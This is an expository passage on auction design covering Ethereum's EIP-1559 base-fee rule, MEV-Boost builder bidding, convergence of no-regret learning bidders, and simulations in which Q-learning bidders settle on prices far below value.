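Ordinary users had a different problem with first-price fees. They had to guess a price from recent blocks, and overpaid if demand was lower than they expected. On 5 August 2021, Ethereum adopted a reform called EIP-1559, which sets a base fee that every transaction in a block must pay. The network destroys this fee instead of giving it to the miner, because miners who kept it could secretly refund part of it to users in exchange for business.

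The reform doubled the maximum block size to 30 million units of gas but set a target of 15 million. After each block, the base fee changes by the rule

next base fee = base fee × [1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target) / target].

Suppose the base fee is 40 gwei. A full block uses twice the target amount of gas, so it raises the fee by 12.5%, to 45 gwei. A block that uses 22.5 million units of gas would instead raise it to 42.5 gwei, and an empty block would lower it to 35. Six full blocks in a row, which took about 80 seconds at the time, double the fee.

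Each user also offers a tip to the miner and can set a maximum for the base fee and tip combined. With a tip of 2 gwei and a maximum of 60, a user pays 52 when the base fee is 50. If the base fee is 59, the user pays 60 and the miner gets only 1 gwei. If the base fee is 61, the transaction waits.

Users still pay the tips they bid, so a first-price auction remains on top of the base fee. When blocks have spare room, a small tip is enough, and users have little need to guess what others will bid. But the base fee does not determine whose transaction goes first, so bots still have to compete for that in some other way.

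Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, compared a period of about two weeks before the reform with a two-week period later in August. They used their own computers in four cities to record when each transaction first appeared.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait in a typical block | 16.9 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Median wait in the slowest quarter of blocks | at least 34.0 seconds | at least 18.6 seconds |

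Fees changed little at first. They rose about two weeks later, but Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the reform caused the rise. Waiting times fell even for users who kept bidding the old way. Easier bidding and the larger maximum block size may each explain part of the drop, but the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

They also measured how much fees varied within a block by dividing the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles by the median. According to their statistical model, this spread rose from 0.26 to 0.34 immediately after the reform but would fall to 0.10 if everyone adopted the new way of bidding. The 0.10 figure is an extrapolation, because many users had not yet switched. Fees also varied over time, which this measure does not capture. The base fee ranged from about 30 to 200 gwei in the weeks after the reform, with occasional higher peaks.

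### When the base fee itself oscillates

Some of that movement reflects changing demand, but the update rule can make the fee swing even when demand is constant. Suppose there are always enough users to fill a block, and each will pay up to 50 gwei. At a base fee of 48, the block is full, so the fee rises to 54. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 47.25. It then goes to 53.2, 46.5 and 52.3, and keeps jumping across 50.

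Whether the fee oscillates depends on how sharply demand responds to it near the clearing price, the fee at which blocks exactly meet the target. Suppose the fee is 1% too high and this cuts demand by 8%. The rule then lowers the fee by an eighth of 8%, or 1%, which corrects the error. If demand instead falls by 16%, the rule lowers the fee by 2%, leaving it 1% too low. With any stronger response, the errors grow. The fee is therefore most likely to oscillate when many users place nearly the same value on a place in the block.

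A step smaller than an eighth would help in this example but would not rule out the problem. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) proves that for any step size, some distribution of values makes the base fee chaotic, so the fee may never settle at one level or repeat a regular cycle.

Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that the long-run average block size is between the target and about 6.3% above it, however the fee behaves.

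The overshoot occurs because a full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875 = 0.984, slightly lowering it. If every block is either full or empty, about 53.1% of them must be full to stop the fee from drifting down. The average block is then 2 × 53.1%, or about 106.3%, of the target. An exponential version of the rule would remove this bias, since the increase after a full block would exactly cancel the decrease after an empty one.

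Blocks averaged about 2.9% above target at first. The overshoot fell to about 2.0% after Ethereum replaced its miners in 2022 and began producing blocks at regular intervals. So the price can be very unstable while the average quantity sold stays close to target. But an average close to target is little evidence that space is allocated well. In the example with users who will pay 50 gwei, each empty block makes them wait needlessly.

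### Builders who revise their bids until the deadline

By the time of the reform, many bots had stopped competing on the public network and were sending transactions privately through a service called Flashbots, often with a direct payment to the miner. Liu and colleagues found that these payments rose from about 15% to about 30% of miners' revenue, excluding fixed rewards, mainly because miners no longer received the base fee.

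Since 2022, Ethereum has divided time into 12-second slots and chosen one participant, the proposer, to supply the block in each. Most proposers sell this job through a system called MEV-Boost. Trading bots send their transactions and payments to specialized firms called builders. Each builder assembles a whole block and bids to have the proposer use it. Intermediaries called relays collect the bids and hide each block's contents until the proposer has committed to it. The highest bidder wins and, under the basic rule, pays its bid.

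| | Sealed first-price auction | Priority gas auction | MEV-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals see bids | No | Yes, after a delay | Yes, after a delay |
| Bidders can lower a bid | No | No | Yes, if they cancel in time |
| Losers pay | Nothing | Gas for a failed transaction | Nothing |
| Bidding ends | At a set time | When a miner finds a block | Around the end of the slot |

Daian and colleagues expected sealed bidding to become the norm once blocks came at predictable times, because everyone would know the deadline and could wait until the last moment, when nobody has time to respond. MEV-Boost instead has open bidding, but bidders have a strong incentive to bid late.

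A rising bid in MEV-Boost does not always mean that rivals are pushing up the price. New transactions keep arriving during the slot, so a block is usually worth more at the end than at the beginning. Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions*, built this into simulations of four strategies that earlier research had observed:

- Naive builders always bid their full limit, which is the current value of their block minus a profit margin.
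- Adaptive builders bid slightly more than the current highest bid if their limit allows it, and otherwise bid their limit.
- Last-minute builders bid nothing until just before the deadline, then bid their limit.
- Bluffing builders bid far more than their block is worth, then cancel and bid their limit near the deadline.

A bluff makes adaptive builders reveal what they can pay. Since they can't beat the false bid, they bid their limit, and they may have no time to lower it after the bluffer cancels. The proposer can defeat the bluff by asking the relay for bids several times and keeping a high bid that the bluffer later tries to withdraw. Wu and colleagues assumed that proposers do not do this.

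Each simulated auction had twelve builders: four naive, four adaptive, and either four last-minute or four bluffing. Wu and colleagues ran 10,000 auctions for each setting. When the auction always ended at exactly 12 seconds, last-minute bidding worked well as long as rivals had no time to respond. In one set of runs, adaptive builders needed 50 milliseconds to respond, so last-minute builders had an advantage only if they bid within the final 50 milliseconds.

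Even with time to respond, adaptive builders won only about 28% of auctions, while each of the other two groups won about 36%. As adaptive builders reacted to one bid, their rivals were already submitting the next. All three groups drew their block values from the same distribution, so each should have had the most valuable block about a third of the time. This suggests that adaptive builders sometimes lost with the best block, although Wu and colleagues did not measure allocative efficiency directly.

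When the deadline was uncertain, last-minute builders who aimed for exactly 12 seconds bid too late in half of the auctions, and their win rate fell to about 18%. Bluffing builders did far worse because they failed to cancel in time in about half of the auctions and so won 65% of them, at an average loss of 0.12 ether per auction. Bidding 0.2 seconds earlier protected both groups if the closing time varied only slightly, but it removed the advantage of surprise.

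These results show how given strategies perform against each other, but not which ones builders would choose. A builder losing 0.12 ether per auction would soon stop bluffing, and other builders would then adjust their strategies.

Speed helped every strategy. Being 10 milliseconds faster raised a builder's win rate by about 0.7%, because the builder could include transactions that arrived later. In a separate comparison of naive builders, however, access to private transactions mattered more than speed. Faster relays also helped the proposer slightly. Each 10 milliseconds of added delay lowered the winning bid by about 0.07% of the total value available. Wu and colleagues call the ratio of the winning bid to that total "auction efficiency", but it measures the proposer's revenue, not whether the builder with the highest value won.

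Bidding records also suggest that private transactions matter. *Private Order Flows and Builder Bidding Dynamics* (2024) examined 100,000 blocks from February and March 2024. The top three builders won over 90% of these blocks while bidding less than 80% of their blocks' value. Smaller builders bid a larger share but won less often, which fits the tendency of weaker bidders to shade their bids less.

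Some of that strength comes from exclusive deals. *Boost+* (2026) gives the example of Banana Gun, a trading service whose large order volume can give the builder Titan a dominant position. A builder with orders that nobody else can include may have the most valuable block, so a concentrated market is not in itself evidence of misallocation.

### The auctions in 2026

MEV-Boost still ran the market in late 2026. According to *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), builders may submit thousands of bids in a single slot, and many place their equipment near the relays to gain milliseconds. *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) cites bidding data in which the dominant builders bid aggressively late in the slot. In October 2026, five relays handled about 90% of block production. Some of them, including Ultrasound, now reduce the winner's payment towards the second-highest bid.

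Speed can still affect who wins after that change. *From PBS to ePBS* models a fast builder and a slow one in a second-price auction that may end after one round of bids or continue to a second. Only the fast builder can see the first-round bids before making its second bid. In one equilibrium, if the fast builder is going to lose the second round, it raises its losing bid to the level of the slow builder's first bid. This costs it nothing but makes the slow builder pay more. The slow builder therefore keeps its first bid low, so the fast builder can win cheaply if the auction ends after the first round.

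If each builder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the auction ends early half the time, the slow builder's first bid is half its value. The fast builder then beats a higher-value rival in one auction out of eight, and the auction loses about 3% of the achievable value. The same auction has another equilibrium in which both builders bid their true values and no value is lost. The model therefore shows that speed can cause misallocation under this rule, but not that it does so in the real market.

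Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will let builders send bids to the proposer without a relay. The winning builder will pay its full bid. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reported in late November that developers would activate the upgrade on a test network on 15 December but had not set a date for the main network.

A builder could watch the open bids at a relay while sending its own bid privately to the proposer. Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel (2026), in *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets*, expect this to push the market towards sealed first-price bidding, because if every builder did it, there would soon be no open bids to watch. The shift depends on proposers keeping bids secret. When at least two builders are fast enough to respond, a proposer gains by showing them the bids it has received, although it would gain more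 if it could credibly promise in advance not to show them.

Without such a promise, builders may hide what their blocks are worth. *From PBS to ePBS* describes another equilibrium in which builders with low values open at zero, while those with high values bid more than they would in a plain first-price auction so that the proposer accepts immediately. If everyone opens at zero, the proposer waits for another round. The highest-value builder still wins, but the network is more likely to reject a late block, and a rejected block loses its whole value.

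## When learning algorithms settle on stable bids

A bidder that reacts only to its rival's latest bid can keep a bidding war going indefinitely, as advertisers did at Overture. Much modern bidding software instead scores each possible bid by how it would have performed over all past rounds, so one surprising round changes its behavior only a little. This often steadies the bids, but in some auctions they never settle, and in others the known guarantees apply only after years of bidding.

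### Choosing bids by their past profits

Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret algorithm. It keeps a running total of what each possible bid would have earned in past rounds, and it chooses at random, favoring the bids with the highest totals. The chance of choosing bid b is proportional to

exp(η × total past profit from b),

where η sets how strongly the algorithm favors successful bids. If η is 0.69, each extra unit of past profit doubles a bid's chances relative to the others.

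Suppose a bidder values an item at 4 and can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows the algorithm running against a rival that bids 1, 2, 2 and then 3.

| Round | Chance of bidding 0 | Of bidding 1 | Of bidding 2 | Of bidding 3 | Rival's bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 29% | 41% | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 6% | 18% | 51% | 25% | 2 |
| 4 | 4% | 10% | 57% | 29% | 3 |
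| 5 | 3% | 9% | 51% | 36% | |

In round 1, a bid of 0 would have lost. A bid of 1 would have tied and earned 1.5 on average, a bid of 2 would have earned 2, and a bid of 3 would have earned 1. The algorithm therefore shifts most strongly towards 2. Always bidding 2 would have earned 4 over the four rounds, while the algorithm earns about 2.6 on average, so its regret is about 0.34 per round.

The designer can make the average regret shrink towards zero by letting η fall in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far. The random choice is also necessary, because a rival could exploit a fully predictable algorithm. This version requires data on the highest rival bid in every round. A bidder that sees only its own results has to try different bids to estimate the profit from each.

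Multiplicative weights belongs to a class of algorithms called mean-based, which rarely choose a bid whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines this using a number γ that shrinks to zero over time. If a bid's average past profit trails another's by more than γ times the largest possible value, the algorithm chooses that bid with probability at most γ.

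Mean-based algorithms also include epsilon-greedy, which usually makes the bid with the best average so far but sometimes tries a random one. The simplest is follow the leader, which always makes the bid with the best average. It does not guarantee low regret because it is predictable. Online gradient ascent, which gradually moves probability towards more profitable bids, guarantees low regret but is not mean-based.

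Swap regret is a stricter standard than ordinary regret. It measures how much more a bidder would have earned by replacing every bid of one amount with another, say every 2 with a 3, choosing the best replacement for each amount separately. In the earlier example of bidders with no ordinary regret, two bidders who value the item at 1 always submit the same bid, at one of four levels. If one of them had raised each of its bids by a tiny amount, it would have won every round instead of half, and its profit would have doubled from about 0.27 to 0.54 per round. Its swap regret is therefore about 0.27 per round. Some algorithms keep swap regret low, but Ahunbay and colleagues describe them as often too intricate.

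### Steady averages and steady bids

A price that alternates between 7 and 9 has a steady average of 8. A theorem about average prices or bids therefore gives little information about volatility.

Deng and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the share of rounds in which the bidders play an equilibrium to approach 100%. Bidders can pass this test and still keep departing from equilibrium forever, as long as the departures become rare enough, for example by occurring only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The strictest test, last-iterate convergence, requires each bidder's current strategy to settle down, so that departures eventually stop or their probability in any given round approaches zero.

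### Bidders whose values stay fixed

Deng and colleagues studied mean-based bidders whose values never change. Values and bids are whole numbers, each bidder bids at least 1 below its value, and a random draw settles ties. The outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value, v.

| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds in equilibrium | Current strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Approaches 100% | Settle on v − 1 |
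| Two | Approaches 100%, with both at v − 1 or both at v − 2 | Settle in the v − 1 case, but may not in the v − 2 case |
| One | May not approach 100% | May not settle |

The first two rows hold with probability 1. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) summarizes the theorem as requiring at most two highest-value bidders, but the theorem's guarantees require at least two.

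The bidders reach these results by abandoning low bids one at a time. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 4. Tying at 0 earns each of them 2 on average, while outbidding a rival's 0 with a 1 earns 3, so both learn to stop bidding 0. Tying at 1 earns 1.5 and outbidding it with a 2 earns 2, so they stop bidding 1. But tying at 2 and outbidding it with a 3 both earn 1, so neither bidder has a reason to change its bid, and the price can stay at 2. With a third bidder of equal value, a tie at 2 earns only two-thirds, less than the 1 earned by bidding 3, so all three go on to 3.

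With two bidders, the choice of algorithm, or chance alone, can raise the price the seller receives by 50%. Deng and colleagues ran epsilon-greedy 1,000 times, for 2,000 rounds each, with both bidders valuing the item at 4. Bids settled at 2 in 868 runs and at 3 in the other 132. With multiplicative weights, bids settled at 3 in all 1,000 runs.

The bidders' strategies in each round may not settle at v − 2, because bids of v − 1 and v − 2 perform almost equally well and a mean-based algorithm can choose either. Deng and colleagues constructed an algorithm that never stops returning to the higher bid, but does so in an ever smaller share of rounds.

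Their counterexample for a single highest-value bidder has one bidder with a value of 10 and two with a value of 7. All use follow the leader with a particular way of choosing between equally good bids. Their bids repeat this pattern:

- 7, 6 and 1
- 7, 1 and 6
- 7, 1 and 1

The third set of bids is not an equilibrium, because the first bidder could have won by bidding 2. But it cannot predict when that round will come, and bidding 2 every time would earn less than bidding 7. The other two bidders cannot win at a profit. The bids are therefore out of equilibrium a third of the time, yet the price is always 7 and the highest-value bidder always wins. This shows that bidders can fail to reach equilibrium without causing volatile prices or misallocation.

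In a simulation with only two bidders, whose values were 8 and 6 and who both used epsilon-greedy for 20,000 rounds, the price did move. When the stronger bidder bid 6, the weaker one could win only during the stronger one's random experiments, and its most profitable bid was 3. The stronger bidder then lowered its bid to 5, the weaker one returned to 5 to compete, and the stronger one went back to 6. When both bid 5, the weaker bidder won half the time, which wasted an eighth of the value on average. These episodes became less frequent as the stronger bidder spent a growing share of rounds at 6. With multiplicative weights, the stronger bidder appeared to settle on 6, while the weaker one's losing bids kept changing.

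Ahunbay and colleagues' theorem on gradient ascent covers auctions where a single bidder has the highest value, but its guarantees apply only to averages. Bidders other than the top two may bid anything below their values. When the top two values are 10 and 7, average welfare converges to 10 and average revenue to 7. The guarantee is weaker when the top two values are no more than 2 apart. With values of 8 and 6, for example, average welfare is guaranteed only to be at least 6 and average revenue at least 4.

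### How little low regret guarantees

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) showed in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that when no bidder has any ordinary regret, the seller's average revenue can be as low as 1 − 2/e, or about 26%, of the second-highest value.

In the worst case, two bidders both value the item at 1 and always submit the same random bid, so each wins half the time. The probability that this bid is x or less is 0.368/(1 − x), so about 37% of the bids are zero and none is above 0.63. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid x in this range would win with probability 0.368/(1 − x) and make a profit of 1 − x when it won, earning 0.368 per round on average. Each bidder already earns that much, so it has no regret. The seller receives the remaining 0.264.

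Such low prices are impossible with more bidders. If n bidders all have the same value, revenue is at least a fraction 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value. This minimum is 59% with three bidders, 91% with five and 99.9% with ten.

Even when both bidders have low regret, the lower-value bidder can also win some rounds. If neither bids above its value, low regret still allows total welfare to fall to about 81% of the maximum. In that worst case, the bidders' values are 1 and about 0.73, and the lower-value bidder wins about 68% of the rounds. Ordinary learning algorithms may never come near this outcome.

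Low swap regret rules out these patterns. Feldman and colleagues prove that if no bidder has any swap regret, the highest-value bidder always wins and the price is never below the second-highest value. To see why, suppose the lowest price were below that value. At least one of the top two bidders would win at most half of the rounds near that price. That bidder could win all of them at almost the same price by raising its bid slightly in just those rounds. If bidders also never bid above their values, the price stays at the second-highest value.

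### How long "eventually" can be

These results describe the limit after infinitely many rounds. Ipsen and Skoulakis worked out how fast revenue approaches it when bidders have low swap regret. In their model, values lie between 0 and 1 and bids are multiples of 1/k. If each bidder's swap regret is at most r per round, average revenue is at least

v₂ − 3/k − 2rk²,

where v₂ is the second-highest value. The term 3/k is a loss from the coarse bid steps, and 2rk² is a loss from incomplete learning. With the best general guarantee on swap regret, reducing the learning loss to ε takes on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds.

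The table puts numbers into this formula, ignoring constant factors. It assumes a second-highest value of 1 and one auction every millisecond.

| Bid step (1/k) | Learning loss (ε) | Rounds | Time | Guaranteed average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 million | 2.8 hours | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 trillion | 32 years | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 trillion | 3,200 years | 0.96 |

In simulations with a bid step of 0.1, average revenue rose above v₂ − 0.1 much sooner than the theory guarantees. Finer steps eventually gave higher revenue but took longer. Ipsen and Skoulakis conjecture that the actual learning loss is proportional to r, without the factor k². If so, the number of rounds would be on the order of k/ε², and the 3,200 years in the last row would fall to about 17 minutes.

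The proof by Deng and colleagues gives an even looser time bound, which grows exponentially with the highest value. If three bidders all value an item at 4 and use epsilon-greedy, experimenting with probability 1/√t in round t, the proof guarantees that bids of 0 and 1 are rare only after about 230 billion rounds. That is about seven years at one auction per millisecond, whereas the two-bidder simulations had all settled within 2,000 rounds. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to how fast real bidders learn.

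### When values change every round

Fixed values are plausible when, for example, the same few travel agencies compete repeatedly for an ad slot about hotel booking. In many other auctions, a bidder's value changes with each item, so its algorithm has to learn what to bid for each value.

Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, studied two bidders whose values are equally likely to be any multiple of 1/H up to 1. Both bid randomly for a long time, then switch to a mean-based algorithm. The paper proves that in any later round, not just on average across rounds, a bidder with value v is very likely to bid at least v/2 but less than v/2 + 1/H, which is close to the equilibrium bid.

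Much of the learning happens in the random phase. Against a rival whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a bid of b wins with probability b and earns (v − b)b on average. The best bid is v/2, which is also the equilibrium bid, so the bidders learn the equilibrium bid before they start competing. For most other distributions of values, the best reply to random bids would differ from the equilibrium bid.

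Random bids ignore the bidder's own value, so each bidder also loses about 0.08 per round on average, when it could earn about 0.17 in equilibrium. If H is 10 and γ is 1/√t, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion rounds of random bidding to guarantee that a bidder later bids correctly 90% of the time. Here too, the simulations converged much faster than the theory predicts.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* proves that bids settle without a random phase if every bidder keeps adjusting its bid at each value in the direction that raises its expected profit. With two bidders and uniform values, the adjustment is

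change in bid = step size × [−v + (v − bid)/slope],

where the slope is how much bids rise when value rises by 1. The term −v is the cost of paying more in the auctions the bidder would win anyway. The other term is the profit from extra wins. It is smaller when the slope is steep, because the rival's bids are then more spread out and a small increase overtakes fewer of them.

Suppose both bidders start by bidding 80% of their values. The expression in brackets is then −v + 0.2v/0.8 = −0.75v, so they lower their bids. With a step size of 0.1, the share of value they bid falls from 80% to 73%, then 66%, 61% and 58%, and continues towards the equilibrium share of 50%.

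With two bidders, the largest error in their bids shrinks exponentially. With n ≥ 3 bidders, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t^(1/(n−2)), where t is time. Reducing the error to a tenth then takes 10 times as long with three bidders, 1,000 times as long with five and 100 million times as long with ten. A bidder with a low value almost never beats that many rivals, so changing its bid has little effect on its profit. The proof assumes that all bidders use the same strategy and update it identically. Whether bids still converge when each bidder learns independently is an open question.

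### A cycle that never ends

Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, found a simple auction in which even two identical learners never settle. Each bidder has a value of 1 with probability one-third and 0 otherwise. The possible bids are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both use fictitious play, meaning they always make the bid that would do best against the overall record of past bids.

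A bidder with a value of 0 bids 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with a value of 1 chooses at random among 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with probabilities of 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. But even a slight departure from these proportions grows. High-value bids then cycle from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3 and back to 0.1.

Each cycle is longer than the last, because a longer record takes more rounds to outweigh. By Heymann's equations, a cycle that starts in round 1,000 lasts until round 6,000. High-value bidders bid 0.2 until about round 1,560, then 0.3 until about round 3,780, then 0.1 for the rest of the cycle. The next cycle lasts until round 36,000. Even the running average of the bids never settles. Yet the allocation is efficient throughout, because a bidder with a value of 1 always outbids one with a value of 0.

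The cycle depends on how the auction treats ties. When Heymann changed the rule so that neither bidder earns anything from a tie, fictitious play converged to an equilibrium. Heymann concedes that this rule would be hard to justify in a real auction, but it is useful for computing equilibria. In many settings with small enough bid steps, the resulting bids are also close to an equilibrium under the usual tie rule.

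### When low regret leaves only one outcome

Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, asked what low regret alone guarantees when all bidders' values come from the same distribution. They assume that the bidders always use the same strategy as one another, as when a company trains bidding software against copies of itself. Under some technical conditions, low regret then leads to the equilibrium, or close to it when bid steps are small, in either of two cases:

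- The distribution function F(v) is strictly concave, which means that low values are more common than high ones.
- The algorithm considers only strategies in which a higher value always leads to a higher bid. Ahunbay and Bichler knew of no algorithm with this restriction.

Otherwise, bidders with different values may pool, that is, submit the same low bid. The table shows why the distribution matters, using two bidders and a value of 0.9. It compares winning for certain at the equilibrium bid with pooling at zero, where each bidder wins half the time and pays nothing.

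| F(v) | More common values | Equilibrium bid | Profit from a certain win at that bid | Profit from pooling at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √v | Low | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| v | None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| v² | High | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When high values are common, equilibrium bids are high, and a bidder gains more by winning half the time for free than by winning every time at the equilibrium bid. Low regret then no longer rules out pooling. Pooling cuts the seller's revenue and can also misallocate the item, because chance decides whether it goes to a bidder with a value of 0.9 or one with a value of 0.2.

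Strict concavity is a demanding condition that even a bell curve doesn't meet. Numerical results suggest that bids also stabilize under the uniform distribution, the borderline case in the table.

Where the outcome is unique, bidders must be close to equilibrium in almost every round, because the equilibrium has one bid for each value and a mixture of widely different bids could not match it. Bidders can still depart from it occasionally, and the price still varies as values change. With two bidders and uniform values, the price can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Where the outcome is not unique, bids may still settle at the equilibrium, but this depends on the algorithm, and low regret alone does not guarantee it.

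## How learning algorithms can end up bidding far below value

Most of the algorithms in the previous section need to know the highest rival bid after every round, but in some auctions a losing bidder learns only that it lost. Bidding software then has to learn from the result of the one bid it made. In simulations, two bidders that learn this way can end up paying about a quarter of what the item is worth to them. This is a severe case of bid suppression, in which bids stay below the competitive level, whether or not anyone agreed to keep them there.

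### Learning from one bid at a time

Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate, Q(b), of the long-run payoff from each possible bid b. After bidding b and earning a profit of r, it updates that one estimate by the rule

new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × [r + γ × (highest current Q)].

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest result, and the discount factor γ is the weight on future profits. The estimates for all other bids do not change.

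Suppose two bidders both value an item at 1 and keep bidding 0.20. Each wins half the time and earns 0.80 when it wins, or 0.40 per round on average. If γ is 0.99, a steady 0.40 per round is worth 0.40 / (1 − 0.99) = 40. If α is 0.05, a win changes an estimate of 40 to

0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (0.80 + 0.99 × 40) = 40.02,

and a loss changes it to 39.98. A loss therefore lowers the estimate by only 0.05%. If γ were zero, the estimate would be 0.40 and a loss would lower it by 5%. A high discount factor makes the bidder slow to abandon a bid that has stopped winning.

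As in the epsilon-greedy method, the bidder usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but tries a random one with a small probability ε. If it tries 0.25 while its rival bids 0.20, it certainly wins and earns 0.75. If the estimate for that bid is 39, one such win raises the estimate to about 39.07. After 27 wins, the estimate passes 40 and the bidder switches to 0.25. With 19 possible bids and an ε of 0.001, the bidder randomly tries each bid about once in 19,000 rounds, so the switch takes about half a million rounds.

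### Bids at a quarter of value

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning bidders with these values of α and γ. Both bidders valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They experimented in 2.5% of rounds at first and less and less often after that. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000,000 auctions each.

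| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Average price once bids settled | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Average profit per bidder per round | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Allocative efficiency | 100% | 100% |

Under the second-price rule, both bidders always ended up bidding 0.95, the competitive level. Under the first-price rule, the final price differed widely from run to run, and on average the seller lost three-quarters of its revenue. All of that money went to the bidders. The low bids did not cause any misallocation, because the item was worth the same to both bidders.

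These bidders are not in equilibrium. If both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 per round, but either could earn 0.70 by bidding 0.30 until its rival responded. Their regret is therefore large, about 0.33 per round in this example, so the previous section's guarantees for low-regret bidders do not apply.

### How bids meet again at a low level

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low prices to what happens after one of two tied bidders changes its bid. Suppose bidders A and B both start by bidding 0.20.

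1. A's experiments show that 0.25 earns more, so A switches to it.
2. B now loses every round. Its estimate for 0.20 slowly falls until it starts trying other bids.
3. If B settles on 0.25, the two tie again, and each earns 0.375 per round instead of the earlier 0.40.
4. A's estimate for 0.25 falls, but its estimate for 0.20 still dates from when B was bidding 0.20 too. A therefore goes back to 0.20. If B also tries lower bids around that time, they tie at 0.20 again.

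When the bids differ, the higher bidder behaves differently under the two auction rules. Suppose A values the item at 1 and bids 0.60, while B bids 0.20. In a first-price auction, A earns 0.40 but could earn 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it lowers its bid towards B's. In a second-price auction, A pays 0.20 either way and has no reason to lower its bid. The bidders' next tie therefore tends to be at a lower bid in a first-price auction.

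Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second-price rule has a best bid that doesn't depend on rivals | Charge a mixture of the winning and losing bids, so that no such bid exists | Bidders still competed fully when the price was close to the losing bid |
| Random experiments find fewer profitable higher bids in first-price auctions | Allow experiments only one step up or down | First-price bids stayed low and second-price bids high |
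| Low second-price bids would last, but bidders never find them | Start both bidders at 0.40 and increase experimentation | Second-price bids rose to the competitive level, and first-price bids stayed low |
| Bidders stop experimenting too early | Keep ε at 0.001 for 100 million auctions | First-price bids were still low most of the time |

A further test made bidders sometimes choose the lowest bid whose estimate was close to the best one. Second-price bids then fell below the competitive level too. This shows that a downward push can suppress bids in both first-price and second-price auctions. It is weaker evidence that the leader's adjustment caused the downward push in the original simulations, because the test made bidders try low bids directly.

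Price stability depends on whether the bidders keep experimenting. Bids settled in nearly every run when experimentation faded, but when it continued for 100 million auctions, they kept moving among several low levels. This happens because each bidder eventually learns to outbid a rival whose bid doesn't change.

Both bidders would earn the most by tying at 0.05, but they rarely did. While both are still trying bids at random, a bid of 0.05 almost never wins, so its estimated payoff falls early. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added bids between −0.30 and 0, which amounted to staying out of the auction, 0.05 won more often in the early rounds, and the bidders then settled on it more often.

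A reserve price, the lowest bid the seller will accept, has a similar side effect. A reserve of 0.20 kept the price from falling below that level but did not restore competition. Because lower bids could not win, it was easier for the bidders to coordinate on the lowest bids still allowed.

Adding rivals discouraged low bids, but not reliably. With three learning bidders, low bids were harder to sustain when γ was 0.99 but returned when it was 0.999. When Banchio and Skrzypacz instead added an outsider that bid at random between 0 and 1, the two learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have maximized their joint profit.

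Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, give a more general theory of such outcomes, which they call spontaneous coupling. Each algorithm experiments independently, but its profit also depends on what the other does, so their estimation errors become correlated. Both tend to switch to competitive behavior at about the same time, earn little because the other is competing too, and switch back. This pattern depends on the algorithms updating their estimates for rarely used actions more slowly than for common ones. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that update every estimate at the same speed avoid it. They also show that, in a model of keyword auctions, coupled algorithms can divide the keywords between them, so that each advertiser wins its share at low prices.

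### What changes when bidders learn the minimum bid to win

Some auctions, including those on Google's ad exchange, tell bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won. With this feedback, a bidder can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once:

new Q(b) = (1 − α) × old Q(b) + α × [R(b) + γ × (highest current Q)],

where R(b) is the profit that bid b would have made. The last term is the same for every bid, so it does not affect which one comes out on top. The ranking soon depends only on what each bid would have earned in the last few dozen rounds.

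Suppose both bidders have just moved from 0.20 to 0.25. Without feedback, their estimate for 0.20 stays high because neither is using that bid. With feedback, both bidders learn every round that 0.20 would have earned nothing, 0.25 earns 0.375 on average, and 0.30 would have earned 0.70. They therefore move up to 0.30 instead of back to 0.20, and 0.35 is then the better bid for the same reason.

The climb stops at about 0.90, where a tie earns 0.05 on average, the same as outbidding the rival. In 500 simulations with this feedback, Banchio and Skrzypacz found that bids ended close to the competitive level. The algorithms' experiments sometimes brought both bids down together, and the climb then started again.

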